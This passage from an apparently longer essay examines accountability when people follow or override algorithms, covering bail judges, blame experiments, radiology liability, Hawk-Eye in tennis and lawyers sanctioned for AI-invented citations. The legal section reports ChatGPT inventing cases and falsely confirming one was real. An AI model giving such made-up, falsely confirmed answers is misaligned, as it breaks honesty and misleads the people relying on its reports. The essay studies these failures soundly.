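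### Judges whose overrides make things worse

Whether judges should override algorithms more often depends on how good their overrides are. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines this in a large mid-Atlantic city where judges frequently overrode a risk assessment in both directions.

A judge's misconduct rate is a poor measure of her skill, because a judge who jails almost everyone will have a low one. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked what the misconduct rate would have been if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest scores. This comparison measures how well a judge chooses whom to release, without penalising her for being more lenient or strict than the algorithm.

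Nobody knows how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Courts in the city assign cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. The researchers used the behavior of defendants released by more lenient judges to estimate how those jailed by stricter ones would have behaved. This involves some extrapolation, but several other methods gave similar results.

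The study found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

A rule that discourages overrides would probably improve most of these judges' decisions and make the best judges' decisions worse. In this city, automation bias is a concern mainly for the minority of judges whose own judgement improves on the algorithm. A judge who checks the file carefully and overrides the algorithm because of an out-of-state address shows more independence, but such an address does not predict misconduct especially well, and the weaker judges gave it too much weight. This overweighting resembles the dilution effect in Tetlock and Boettger's experiment.

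In a survey, the weaker judges said they gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges said they gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and whether a defendant could afford to pay. The better judges were also much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, although they had about as much judicial experience as their colleagues.

The weaker judges also reacted more strongly to alarming events. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they detained more unrelated low-risk defendants, and misconduct rates did not detectably change. Angelova and colleagues see this as a failure to ignore irrelevant information. Albright suggests that judges may instead fear closer scrutiny after such an event. If she is right, accountability to the public made these judges harsher without making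 their decisions more accurate.

These results don't show that Kentucky judges were wrong to override the recommendations. Angelova and colleagues tested how well judges choose whom to release at a given release rate, while Kentucky's legislature wanted to raise the rate itself. A Kentucky judge could agree with every risk score and still think 14 was the wrong cutoff. Albright studied bail decisions but not defendants' later behavior, so her data can't show whether following the recommendations led to better choices.

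A court also could not find its best judges by counting overrides. Angelova and colleagues found that the better and weaker judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm didn't have, and a reason as short as "flight risk" would not reveal that.

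## How juries and the public blame people who used an algorithm

Albright's explanation of the Kentucky results assumes that judges expect less blame if they follow a recommendation and the defendant then commits a crime. *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) quotes the legal scholar Harry Surden, who expects judges to face more blame if they override a recommendation. Researchers have tested such predictions about blame by describing a decision that ended badly and asking people how much the decision-maker was to blame.

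### A judge who grants probation

Ozer and colleagues asked people to read about a judge sentencing a repeat drunk driver. In every version, the judge granted probation and the driver then killed a pedestrian in another drunk-driving accident. The versions differed only in the advice the judge received. In some, the judge decided alone. In others, an algorithm, an experienced probation officer or both recommended either probation, which the judge accepted, or prison, which the judge rejected. Participants then rated how much blame each party deserved, from 1 ("none at all") to 10 ("a great deal").

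The first experiment combined two samples chosen to represent the US population, 2,765 people in all. Judges who followed the algorithm received more blame than judges who decided alone, by about 0.8 of a point (9% of the scale's length). Judges who overrode it received about half a point more (6% of the scale's length). The difference between following and overriding was not statistically significant, and it made no significant difference whether the advice came from software or a probation officer. Participants blamed the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but did not blame the judge any less as a result. The advice also had no effect on whether they would vote for the judge.

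In the second experiment, 1,423 people from a third sample read only about judges who decided alone, followed the algorithm or overrode it. The differences were in the same direction but too small to distinguish from chance. The three samples therefore do not support the idea that following an algorithm protects a judge from blame or that overriding one is especially risky. They provide only weak evidence that using an algorithm attracts extra blame.

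Participants with the most general trust in experts put about 33% more blame on a judge who overrode the algorithm than those with the least. Most participants did not trust experts enough for an override to increase the blame they put on the judge, but a judge whose voters respect experts might have reason to worry about being blamed for one.

Some participants thought that a judge who followed the algorithm had let it do her job, and they blamed her more. One wrote of judges that "they hold the office." In the statistical analysis, this view accounts for about two-thirds of the effect of following the algorithm on blame, but that effect was indistinguishable from zero in the second experiment.

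The version in which the algorithm recommends probation and the judge agrees resembles the situation in Kentucky, but it shows no sign of the protection from blame that Albright assumes in her model. Her model could still be right. In Kentucky the recommendation came from a law, and people might excuse a judge more readily for obeying the legislature than for agreeing with software. Judges may also care more about a newspaper or a district attorney than about the average voter. Or judges may overestimate how much blame they would escape, and a mistaken belief can change their decisions as much as a correct one.

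### Doctors who accept or reject treatment advice

For doctors, the fear has often been that following an algorithm would get them into trouble. Malpractice law has traditionally compared a doctor's treatment with what other doctors normally do, so some legal scholars expected it to punish doctors who followed unusual advice from an AI. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested this in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, analysing 1,356 answers from a representative sample of US adults.

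Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an AI to recommend chemotherapy doses. The AI recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large. The doctor either followed the advice or gave the other dose, and the patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision. A higher rating suggests a lower risk of liability.

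In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with new samples of the US and German public and with 248 German doctors. German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, so doctors' opinions of other doctors matter more there than ordinary jurors' opinions. The table groups the average ratings by the dose the patient received.

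| Dose given, and whether the AI had recommended it | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, AI agreed | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, AI disagreed | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Unusual dose, AI agreed | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, AI disagreed | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In 2020, following the AI's advice raised a doctor's rating by 1.22 points, whichever dose she gave. Giving the standard dose raised it by 0.68 points, whether or not the AI recommended it. The AI's advice therefore affected ratings more than medical custom did. When the AI recommends the standard dose, accepting is clearly better for the doctor's rating, because rejecting the advice loses her both advantages. When it recommends the unusual dose, she has to give up one of them, and the ratings for accepting and rejecting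 were fairly close.

The pattern among the US public was the same three years later, but the AI's agreement improved a doctor's rating by only 0.42 points, about a third as much as before. People may have become less impressed by AI, or the samples may have differed in some other way. The AI's agreement made almost no difference to how the German public rated a doctor who gave the unusual dose. German doctors were more lenient than either public, and their lowest rating went to a colleague who gave the unusual dose against the AI's advice.

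Every doctor in these experiments had an AI, so the ratings can't show whether doctors who have one are blamed less than doctors who don't. Tobia and colleagues also point out that real jurors would hear competing experts on whether the doctor should have trusted the AI.

### Radiologists who miss what an AI finds

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues included doctors who did not use AI in an experiment published in *NEJM AI*. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two invented lawsuits. The radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain in one case, and an abnormality in the chest of a patient who later died in the other.

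| What the jurors learned | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist had no AI | just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and it is known to miss some | about 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |

The radiologist's position was much worse when the AI disagreed with her, and its agreement alone gave her little protection. In the third row, jurors learned the false omission rate, the share of the scans the AI marks as normal that are actually abnormal. Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that people may have "magical thinking about AI" and so expect it to be more accurate than it is. Jurors who knew the AI's error rate were also more sympathetic to a radiologist who wrongly contradicted it.

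Some of the penalty for disagreeing with the AI could reflect a sensible inference about the radiologist's skill. Jurors can use the AI's result as a hint about how hard the scan was to read, which they lack when there is no AI. A bleed was probably visible if the software found it and probably faint if the software missed it too.

*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, which reports a follow-up experiment by the same team, shows that this can't be the whole explanation. In both versions of the case, the AI found the bleed and the radiologist missed it. Among jurors told that she read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 74.7% sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% of those told that she read it both before and after seeing the result. The bleed was just as visible in both versions, so jurors must have been reacting to how she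 worked.

That is encouraging for anyone who hopes juries reward care, but a second reading may look careful without being more accurate. Judging heart sounds before seeing an AI's answer did not make the participants more accurate, though a jury might have viewed them more favorably for it.

### Selfish choices and biased decisions

Following advice reduced punishment in an experiment about selfishness. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025), people chose between keeping 100 points, worth £4, and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a charity that offsets carbon emissions. Some first read advice to be selfish or generous, written by a person or by GPT-4. Another 633 people could spend up to 20 of their own points to punish these choices, and each point they spent took three from the decision-maker.

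Participants spent an average of 5.41 points to punish someone who had acted selfishly without any advice. They spent less if the person had followed advice to be selfish, averaging 4.35 points when a human wrote the advice and 4.33 when an AI did. They spent more if the person had rejected advice to be generous, averaging 6.21 points when the advice came from a human and 6.03 when it came from an AI. Advice to be selfish reduced the punishment by about a fifth, whether a human or an AI wrote it.

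The punishers also divided responsibility between the decision-maker and the adviser, on a scale where 100 meant the adviser was fully responsible. When selfish decision-makers had followed advice, the punishers assigned an average of 37.8 to a human adviser and 35.7 to an AI. The gap is tiny, and Leib and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory.

*The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022), a research summary from MIT, reports a similar result for decisions that seemed racially biased in courts, hiring, university admissions and healthcare. Participants held a biased decision-maker less responsible if an AI had contributed, and the reduction was about as large as for a human adviser, even though they expected algorithms to be less accurate in these areas. This is worrying because when officials accept a fraud flag that fits a stereotype, the software makes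 their bias hard to detect and may also lead people to excuse it.

### Why the results differ

The findings differ partly because the researchers asked different questions. Ozer and colleagues had participants rate each party separately, so participants could blame the algorithm without blaming the judge less. On Leib and colleagues' scale, assigning more responsibility to one party meant assigning less to the other. The mock jurors judged only whether the doctor's conduct was reasonable or met her duty of care, and someone can think a doctor acted reasonably and still blame her. The AI's recommendation bears directly on the jurors' judgment because it suggests what a competent colleague might have done.

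People also seem to blame whoever breaks the rules of a role. *Who's to Blame?*, by Meier, Wylie and Laham, reports three studies of humans and machines acting autonomously in driving, medicine and military decisions, in which whoever violated a norm received more blame, whether human or machine. Deferring to software can look like a failure of duty in a judge, who is supposed to use her own judgement, but a doctor in a hospital that has approved an AI for routine use is probably supposed to take its advice seriously, so rejecting it can look like the failure. This would explain why following advice helped the doctors but not the judges, though nobody has compared the two professions in one experiment.

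People also hold a human less responsible when the human has less control over the decision. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision*, 300 participants read about a legal decision and rated the human's responsibility from 1 to 7. The ratings fell from 5.56 with low AI involvement to 4.44 with moderate involvement and 3.87 with high involvement. The judge in the probation experiment had full power to decide regardless of the algorithm's recommendation, so participants had less reason to excuse her. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* likewise found that people hold a supervisor more responsible for an AI that works under supervision than for one that is fully autonomous.

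People can have less real control over an automated system than they formally hold, and outsiders are poor at noticing this. In *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2020) had one participant work with an automated system while another watched. When the system was far more capable than the person, observers overrated how much the person contributed to the result. A 2022 study of driving reports a similar finding in its title, *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*. If an employer gave an employee nominal power to override an excellent system, outsiders could therefore blame her for its rare mistakes.

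In most of these experiments, the decision causes harm, so the algorithm was wrong if the judge or doctor followed it and right if they overrode it. Participants may therefore penalize overriding partly because the person made a mistake that the algorithm did not. The experiments also leave out everyone whose override prevented harm, because those people never face a jury.

### What a self-protective professional would learn

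A doctor who read only the mock-juror studies would learn not to disagree with an AI that recommends standard care or reports an abnormality. Grayson Baird, who worked on the radiology experiments, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." A radiologist who thinks the AI has raised a false alarm can avoid a lawsuit by ordering another scan anyway, but the patient then bears the anxiety and discomfort of unnecessary tests. She has the same problem as the loan officer, since nobody will sue her for a scan that turned out to be clear.

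But the risk of liability also depends on how often harm occurs. Suppose jurors would find against a doctor in 50% of cases where she followed bad advice from an AI and in 75% of cases where she wrongly rejected good advice. If following the AI harms 10 patients in 1,000, her own judgement would harm 5, and every harmed patient sues, she would lose 5 lawsuits by following it and 3.75 by overriding it. At these rates, overriding carries less legal risk whenever it reduces harm by more than a third, so a doctor who knows that her overrides are that good has no selfish reason to defer. Most doctors don't know this about themselves, and a nervous one will probably focus on the 75% chance of losing if she wrongly rejects good advice.

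The double-reading result suggests that she could also protect herself by recording her own opinion before looking at the AI's. A hospital that wanted fair verdicts could make sure jurors learn the AI's error rate. Both steps would bring the incentive closer to process accountability.

The probation experiments suggest, by contrast, that the public will blame a judge about the same whatever she does with the algorithm's advice, so her best protection is to make good decisions and be able to explain them. The experiments did not test cases where a judge jailed someone unnecessarily, so they don't show whether a recommendation to detain would protect her from criticism.

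### Whether people delegate to avoid blame

Evidence that outsiders excuse some users of algorithms doesn't show that people use algorithms to avoid blame. Maasland and Weißmüller (2022), in *Blame the Machine?*, looked for this motive among 288 young professionals and graduate students in Germany. Participants could delegate decisions about either promoting or dismissing staff to an algorithm. If people delegate to avoid blame, they should be more willing to delegate dismissals than promotions.

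Participants tended to delegate dismissals more, but this depended heavily on whether they had been able to test the algorithm first and on how much they trusted human and machine forecasts. Overall, their aversion to algorithms outweighed any wish to avoid blame. The preference for delegating dismissals may not come from a wish to avoid blame, because dismissing people is unpleasant even when nobody blames you for it. Participants also did not have to face a colleague they had just dismissed, so the experiment may understate how attractive delegation is to a real manager.

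People don't seem to feel less responsible or guilty when they share a decision with a machine instead of another person. Kirchkamp and Strobel (2019) found no difference in either feeling when people divided money jointly with a human or a machine. However, in research by Köbis and others, cited by Leib and colleagues, people cheated more for money when they delegated to an AI. They cheated most when they could give it a goal or training data instead of explicit rules, perhaps because vague instructions made the dishonesty easier to justify to themselves. This shows that delegation can make misconduct easier, but not that the participants would have chosen to delegate for that reason.

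A direct test would randomly vary how much blame people expect and then measure how often they hand the decision over. The closest result is about choosing an adviser. Leib and colleagues report that when experienced managers wanted to share responsibility for a decision, they preferred advice from a human to advice from an algorithm.

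## Tennis umpires reviewed and replaced by a machine

In the cases so far, an algorithm gave advice and a person then decided. Professional tennis reversed the order in 2006. Umpires called balls in or out without help, and a machine could then overturn the call in front of the crowd. Most big tournaments have since replaced their line judges with the machine.

### How Hawk-Eye review works

Hawk-Eye uses six to ten cameras around the court to reconstruct the ball's path and the spot where it landed. Its maker reports an average error of 3.6 mm for a ball 67 mm wide. From March 2006, players at some tournaments could challenge a call, and a large screen then showed everyone in the stadium where the ball had landed. Players had two or three challenges per set and lost one only if the umpire had been right. They rarely ran out, so umpires could almost always be challenged.

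Wrong "out" calls were harder to correct than wrong "in" calls. If an umpire wrongly called a ball in, the challenger usually won the point. A wrong "out" call had already stopped the rally, so the chair umpire, who runs the match, had to judge whether the call had affected play and either award the point or order a replay. That judgement often infuriated one of the players.

Hawk-Eye review is an unusual form of accountability because the umpire never gets to explain the call. The system shows within seconds whether the call was right, and a wrong call is reversed. This is close to pure outcome accountability. For the first couple of years, the formal stakes for umpires hardly changed, because the bodies that grade them did not use Hawk-Eye results. Television replays had already shown viewers some mistakes, but they could not change the result of the point.

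### Umpires' calls before and after review

*Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) examines how Hawk-Eye review affected umpires' first calls. Some tournaments had installed Hawk-Eye before they allowed challenges, so the researchers could measure umpires' accuracy with and without review. The data cover 109 men's singles matches from seven tournaments without review and 589 from 28 tournaments with it, all played between 2005 and 2008.

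The Hawk-Eye records show where each ball landed but not what the umpire called, so the researchers worked out the calls from what happened next. For example, if a ball landed out and the players hit at least three more shots, the umpire had wrongly let play continue. Records of challenges showed which calls Hawk-Eye had reversed. The researchers also watched recordings of 43 matches to check their method.

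Before review, umpires made mistakes on only 0.6% of all balls, but most balls land nowhere near a line, so the table covers close calls. Almog and colleagues estimated the changes. The two approximate starting rates are calculated from other figures in an earlier version of their paper.

| Where the ball landed | Mistakes before review | Change under review |
|---|---|---|
| Within 100 mm of a line, all shots | 13.6% | −1.1 points |
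| Within 100 mm, serves | 13.7% | about 0 |
| Within 100 mm, other shots | 13.6% | −2.3 points |
| Just outside a line, wrongly called in | about 25% | +8.6 points |
| Just inside a line, wrongly called out | about 40% | −4.1 points |

The overall improvement is small and could be due to chance, but it is some evidence against the worry that umpires would get careless once a machine could catch their mistakes. Umpires improved more on shots other than serves, perhaps because extra attention helps more when the ball is slower, but the study does not establish that the improvement differs between the two kinds of shot.

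The clearest change is in the last two rows. For balls within 20 mm of a line, umpires called 42.8% in before their calls could be reviewed and 49.0% afterward. They wrongly called fewer balls out, which stops a rally, and wrongly called more balls in, which lets it continue. Since about half of these balls were out, there were roughly twice as many new mistakes as avoided ones. On serves this close to the line, the mistake rate rose by 7.3 percentage points from 32%.

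Tournaments did not adopt review at random, and almost all the matches without it were played before those with it, so other changes over those years may have contributed to the shift. A leading official told the researchers that umpires' training and the pool of umpires stayed much the same, and that nobody had told umpires to call more close balls in. When the researchers compared only tournaments that appeared in both periods, the shift was still sizeable but less certain.

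### Why umpires called more balls in

Suppose an umpire thinks there is a 45% chance that a serve was in. If both mistakes are equally bad, she should call it out. If wrongly calling it out is 37% worse than wrongly calling it in, she should call a ball in whenever the chance that it was in is above 1/2.37, or about 42%. She would then call this serve in, even though she saw it no better.

The 37% comes from an earlier version of the paper, titled *AI Oversight and Human Mistakes*, which tried to estimate how bad it was for umpires to be overruled. In its model, a correct call was worth 1 to the umpire and an unchallenged mistake was worth 0. To match the umpires' behavior, an overturned "out" call had to be worth −0.37, which is worse than an unchallenged mistake. An overturned "in" call was worth 0.10, about the same as an unchallenged mistake. In another version of the model, which used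 only balls within 20 mm of a line, umpires behaved as if wrong "out" calls had become twice as bad. The current version of the paper no longer includes an estimate. The model treated the whole change in behavior as a response to being overruled, so the estimate would also have included the effect of anything umpires simply learned from Hawk-Eye.

Public correction can affect how carefully umpires watch differently from how they balance the two kinds of mistake, calling a good ball out and calling an out ball in. It gives them a reason to watch more closely, which helps when a closer look can settle the call. The earlier version found that the mistake rate on balls 20 to 100 mm from a line fell by about two percentage points. Nearer the line, the ball is often too hard to see, but an umpire can still choose which kind of mistake to risk. The same version found that on the closest balls umpires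 had become no better at telling in from out, but had changed how sure they needed to be before calling a ball out.

In principle, then, review can make people more careful but less even-handed. In tennis, the shift toward calling balls in made the calls more even, because umpires had been too ready to call close balls out. They may have done so because people tend to see a moving object as slightly further along its path than it is, as research on Wimbledon in 2007 suggested. With review, the mistake rates on the two sides of the line were about 34% and 36%. If umpires had started out too ready to call close balls in, the same pressure would have made their calls less even.

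This also suggests a less troubling explanation, that umpires learned from the screen that they called too many balls out. Their behavior within matches fits either explanation. After Hawk-Eye reversed a call of "in" or "out," umpires were less likely to make the same call on later close balls. They adjusted more after reversals than after challenges that upheld their calls. In one analysis, they appeared to respond more strongly to a reversed "out," as one would expect if they especially disliked that mistake, but a more flexible test did not confirm the difference. Almog and colleagues say they cannot separate embarrassment from learning, concern for reputation or a wish to avoid arguments over replays.

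Whatever the reason, Hawk-Eye gave umpires more to lose from one kind of mistake, the opposite of what Albright describes in Kentucky, where a recommendation protected judges from some of the consequences of one kind of mistake.

### Wimbledon without line judges

From 2007 to 2024, Wimbledon used line judges, and players could challenge their calls. In 2025 it replaced the judges with electronic calling, which used more than 450 cameras on 18 courts (RNZ, 2025), and players could no longer challenge a call. Each match still had a chair umpire, who was to call a line only if the system failed to.

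On July 6, 2025, Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova was one point from leading Sonay Kartal 5-4 in the first set on Centre Court when Kartal hit a ball long and no call came. The umpire, Nico Helwerth, stopped play, made a phone call, announced that the system had been unable to track the point and ordered a replay. Kartal won the replayed point and then the game, but Pavlyuchenkova won the match.

Someone had switched off the tracking on part of one side of the court. The All England Club, which runs Wimbledon, first said this had affected one point, but later said it had lasted a whole game, during which the system missed three calls. According to the club's statement in Gulf News' *Wimbledon apologises to Pavlyuchenkova and Kartal for line-call error*, Helwerth made the first two of these calls himself without knowing the system was off. He consulted the review official only after the third.

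The rules allowed Helwerth to call the third ball out as well. BBC's *'Human error'* quotes the rulebook, under which "the call shall be made by the chair umpire" if the system fails to make one. The players replay the point only if the umpire can't tell where the ball landed. So the replay was correct if Helwerth had not seen the ball properly, as the club's chief executive, Sally Bolton, assumed. Pavlyuchenkova said he told her after the match that he had seen it out. If so, he knew the ball was out and had the authority to call it, but did not.

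Helwerth's hesitation when the ball landed is easy to understand. The system announces balls that are out, so silence can mean either that the ball was in or that the system isn't working. An umpire who hears nothing after a ball that looked out has to work out whether he or the machine is wrong. Helwerth noticed the missing call and stopped the match, so this wasn't a typical omission error. But once he had learned that the system had failed, he had no machine call to defer to. Pavlyuchenkova guessed that he was "scared to take such a big decision," though she had just lost a game over it and could not know.

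### Who answered for the failure

The club apologised to both players, and Bolton took questions from reporters the next day. She would not say who had switched the system off, how it had happened or whether that person would face consequences (Fendrich, 2025, *Wimbledon blames human error for glaring mistake by electronic system*). She did say that Helwerth was also at fault, along with two officials who should have told him that the system was down. Several people contributed to the failure, as in Bovens's problem of many hands, but the club presumably knew who they were.

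The public could identify Helwerth but not the operator who caused the failure. Pavlyuchenkova told him at the next break, "You took the game away from me," and the former champion Pat Cash said on the BBC that it was "mind-boggling" that he had not called the ball out. Bolton blamed "the human part of the operation" and said the technology had worked optimally, but a system that people can turn off without the umpire noticing also has a design fault.

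The club then removed operators' ability to switch off the tracking by hand and said the error could therefore not recur. In Bovens's terms, this is control rather than accountability. Control was probably the better remedy for this kind of slip, because having to answer for a mistake won't make an operator more careful if she doesn't realise she is making it. But it doesn't help an umpire faced with a different failure. RNZ reported that another error drew complaints within days. Reuters' *عطل تقني يوقف تصفيات ويمبلدون* (2026) reports that a fault in the line-calling system stopped play on every court at the Wimbledon qualifying tournament in June 2026, the second disruption that week.

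For the 2026 tournament, the club also added scoreboard signs that show "out" and "fault" calls. AP's *Wimbledon introduces video review on six courts for this year's tournament* (2026) quotes the club attributing the change to feedback on the new system. A player who misses the sound of a call can now see it, but a blank scoreboard presumably leaves the same doubt as silence did.

Six courts also got video review for decisions the chair umpire still makes, such as whether the ball bounced twice or touched a player. Players can request any number of these reviews (Wimbledon, 2026), but they still can't challenge the electronic line calls (Reuters, *Wimbledon to introduce video review technology*, 2026). That may be reasonable given the system's average error of a few millimetres, but a player who thinks it has made a mistake has nobody on court who can reconsider the call.

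### Decisions without a quick answer

Machine review is usually harder than it is in tennis. Umpires repeatedly make the same yes-or-no decision, and Hawk-Eye measures where the ball landed regardless of the call. Bail judges get no such feedback about the people they jail. They may also have information the algorithm lacks, so they may be right when they disagree with it. One judge, for example, detained a man because of the magazine in his gun.

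If software could publicly reverse judges' decisions, judges would have a strong reason to predict what it would do and decide accordingly. Participants in Tetlock's experiments similarly shifted their stated views toward their audience's when they knew its politics. Conformity does little harm in tennis because Hawk-Eye is nearly always right, but in a courtroom it could lead judges to disregard the knowledge that justified having a judge.

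A machine can settle arguments only where people have already agreed to accept its answer, and even tennis has no such agreement on clay, where the ball leaves a mark that umpires can inspect. At the French Open in 2026, an umpire examined a mark and ruled that João Fonseca's shot had touched the line, which denied Casper Ruud the set. The Independent's *Why does the French Open not have electronic line calling?* (2026) reports that Hawk-Eye later showed the ball out. A senior official of the men's tour had explained in 2009 that the tour did not use Hawk-Eye on clay because its result might differ from the mark the umpire was pointing at.

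The tendency to avoid the mistake that is most awkward to correct is more likely to carry over to other settings. Almog and colleagues give the example of fraud checks at a bank, where releasing a payment that staff wrongly blocked is different from recovering money they wrongly let through. They also point to baseball, where studies of a challenge system introduced in 2026 found that umpires shifted their decisions in response to pressure from challenges. But in baseball, as in tennis, the correct call is known quickly, and nobody has yet shown the same effect in a bank or a hospital. The direction of any shift would depend on how the review worked. If software reviewed only the loans that an officer approved, she could avoid being corrected by refusing more people.

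An organisation could easily miss such a change in its own staff. The tennis researchers had to reconstruct the calls umpires made before Hawk-Eye corrected them. A bank that keeps only the final decision on each loan could not reconstruct its officers' first decisions. Its records might show fewer mistakes every year while those first decisions became increasingly one-sided.

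## Lawyers, judges and other experts who sign reasons an AI supplied

Lawyers and judges give reasons for almost everything they do, whereas a tennis umpire never has to explain a call. Language models such as ChatGPT can now write those reasons for them. The software that rated the baker's loan gave the officer only a number, so she had to explain the decision herself. A chatbot could also write the refusal letter, and its letter might well read better than hers.

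People who gave reasons for a decision used to be more likely to have those reasons and be able to defend them, because someone who wrote an explanation usually had to think of it first. With a chatbot, a person can give excellent reasons without having any. For example, a loan officer who refuses a baker gives reasons when she signs a letter the chatbot wrote. She also has reasons if something in the baker's accounts led her to refuse him, even though the chatbot wrote the letter. She can defend them if she has an answer when he phones to ask why an old debt counted against him.

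### What a lawyer's signature certifies

In US federal courts, a lawyer must sign every written motion, and people without a lawyer must sign their own. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who presents a motion certifies, among other things, that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports their legal claims, and that their factual claims have evidence behind them or probably will. They certify this to the best of their knowledge and belief, formed "after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances."

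A lawyer may sign a document she did not write, and junior colleagues have always drafted documents for senior ones to sign. She may also sign text from a chatbot if she has made a reasonable inquiry into what it says. A lawyer who cites a case she has never looked up has not made a reasonable inquiry.

A judge who suspects a breach of Rule 11 must let the lawyer respond before imposing a sanction. The sanction can be a reprimand, a penalty paid to the court or an order to pay the opponent's legal costs, but it must be no harsher than is needed to deter a repeat. The lawyer's firm normally shares the responsibility. If the opponent asks for the sanction, the lawyer first has 21 days to avoid it by withdrawing the document. Rule 11 contains all the parts of accountability as Bovens defines it, which makes it a much stronger measure than the notices about responsibility that Liu and Wu showed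 to doctors.

### Invented cases in New York and London

The first well-known case was *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawsuit over a knee injured by a serving cart on a flight. Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, used ChatGPT to research a reply to the airline, and his colleague Peter LoDuca signed it without reading the cases it cited. Six of them did not exist. When the airline's lawyers said they could not find the cases, Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered copies. The two lawyers went back to ChatGPT and filed the text it produced.

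In June 2023 Judge Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to the judges to whom ChatGPT had attributed the invented opinions. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool. Because he had raised the matter himself, precedent in his court required bad faith, not just carelessness. He found it largely in how the lawyers behaved after the airline questioned the cases, when they defended reasons that neither had checked.

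The English High Court decided two similar cases together in June 2025, in a ruling known as *Ayinde*. In one, a barrister acting for a homeless man against a London council had cited five cases that did not exist. When the council objected, the law centre that had instructed her called the mistakes "cosmetic errors." The barrister denied having used AI to write the document, and the court did not believe her account of where the cases came from. In the other, a solicitor whose client was suing a bank for £89 million had cited 45 authorities, 18 of which were invented. He had relied on research his client had done with AI tools.

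The court referred both lawyers to their regulators. It held that the barrister's conduct was serious enough for contempt proceedings but decided not to start them, partly because she was junior and others may have failed to supervise her. The court kept lawyers' individual duty but concluded that guidance to them was not enough, so it also told the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical measures. A later court could ask those leaders what they had done.

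### What a rising count can show

The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about material that AI invented, mostly citations. It held 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, about 90% of them written that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By early June 2026 it held 1,545, according to *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). The legal software company Vaquill found 2,184 on October 12, 2026, including 1,492 from the United States.

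The total is still rising, but its growth appears to have stopped accelerating in 2026. The database grew by about five cases a day from December to June, and at about the same rate from June to October. Courts wrote fewer than two such decisions a day in 2025, though Charlotin may have added some older ones since.

None of this shows whether lawyers have become more or less careful. Suppose 1,000 lawyers use AI one year and 10 of them cite an invented case in a filing, and the next year 5,000 use it and 25 do. The count would more than double even though the share of users making the mistake had halved. Calculating the rate would require knowing how many filings involved AI, and nobody records that. Detection has probably changed too, since opponents now know to look for invented cases.

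The database also leaves a lot out. It includes only decisions in cases where AI produced invented content, according to Charlotin's description in beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases*. That excludes most uses of AI and many fake citations, because an error that a colleague catches before filing, or that no one ever catches, leads to no decision. Many of the people who are caught have no lawyer, so they have no law licence at risk. Riana Pfefferkorn's analysis for Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and the internet, found that when lawyers were caught, the filing usually came from the plaintiff's side.

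The count shows that other lawyers kept making the same mistake despite the publicity around *Mata*. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) recalled that in 2023 he had expected the publicity to prevent this.

### Why personal liability has not ended the errors

A lawyer who is sure that a citation is real doesn't think the penalty for false citations applies to her, so it deters her much less than a lawyer who suspects the citation may be false. Schwartz even asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and the answer was yes.

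In both *Mata* and the claim against the bank, the person responsible for the document had not done the research. LoDuca trusted a colleague, and the solicitor trusted his client. Rule 11 makes the signer responsible for an inquiry, but a signer can easily assume that someone else has already made it. The pairs of students in Skitka's simulator may have made the same assumption about checking the gauges.

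Even legal research tools that retrieve real documents and write answers from them can invent things. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found they did so at rates of 17% to 33%. Newer versions may do better, but a tool that is usually right gives a busy lawyer less reason to check, and checking every case uses up some of the time the tool saved.

UNC Law Library also describes a new rule in one US state that requires people filing court documents to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited." Any reasonable inquiry would already include this check, but the rule names the error to look for. That may help, because in Kupfer and colleagues' experiment with recruiters, a warning about errors increased checking on some measures, while a statement of responsibility did not.

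### People who stop saying "I don't know"

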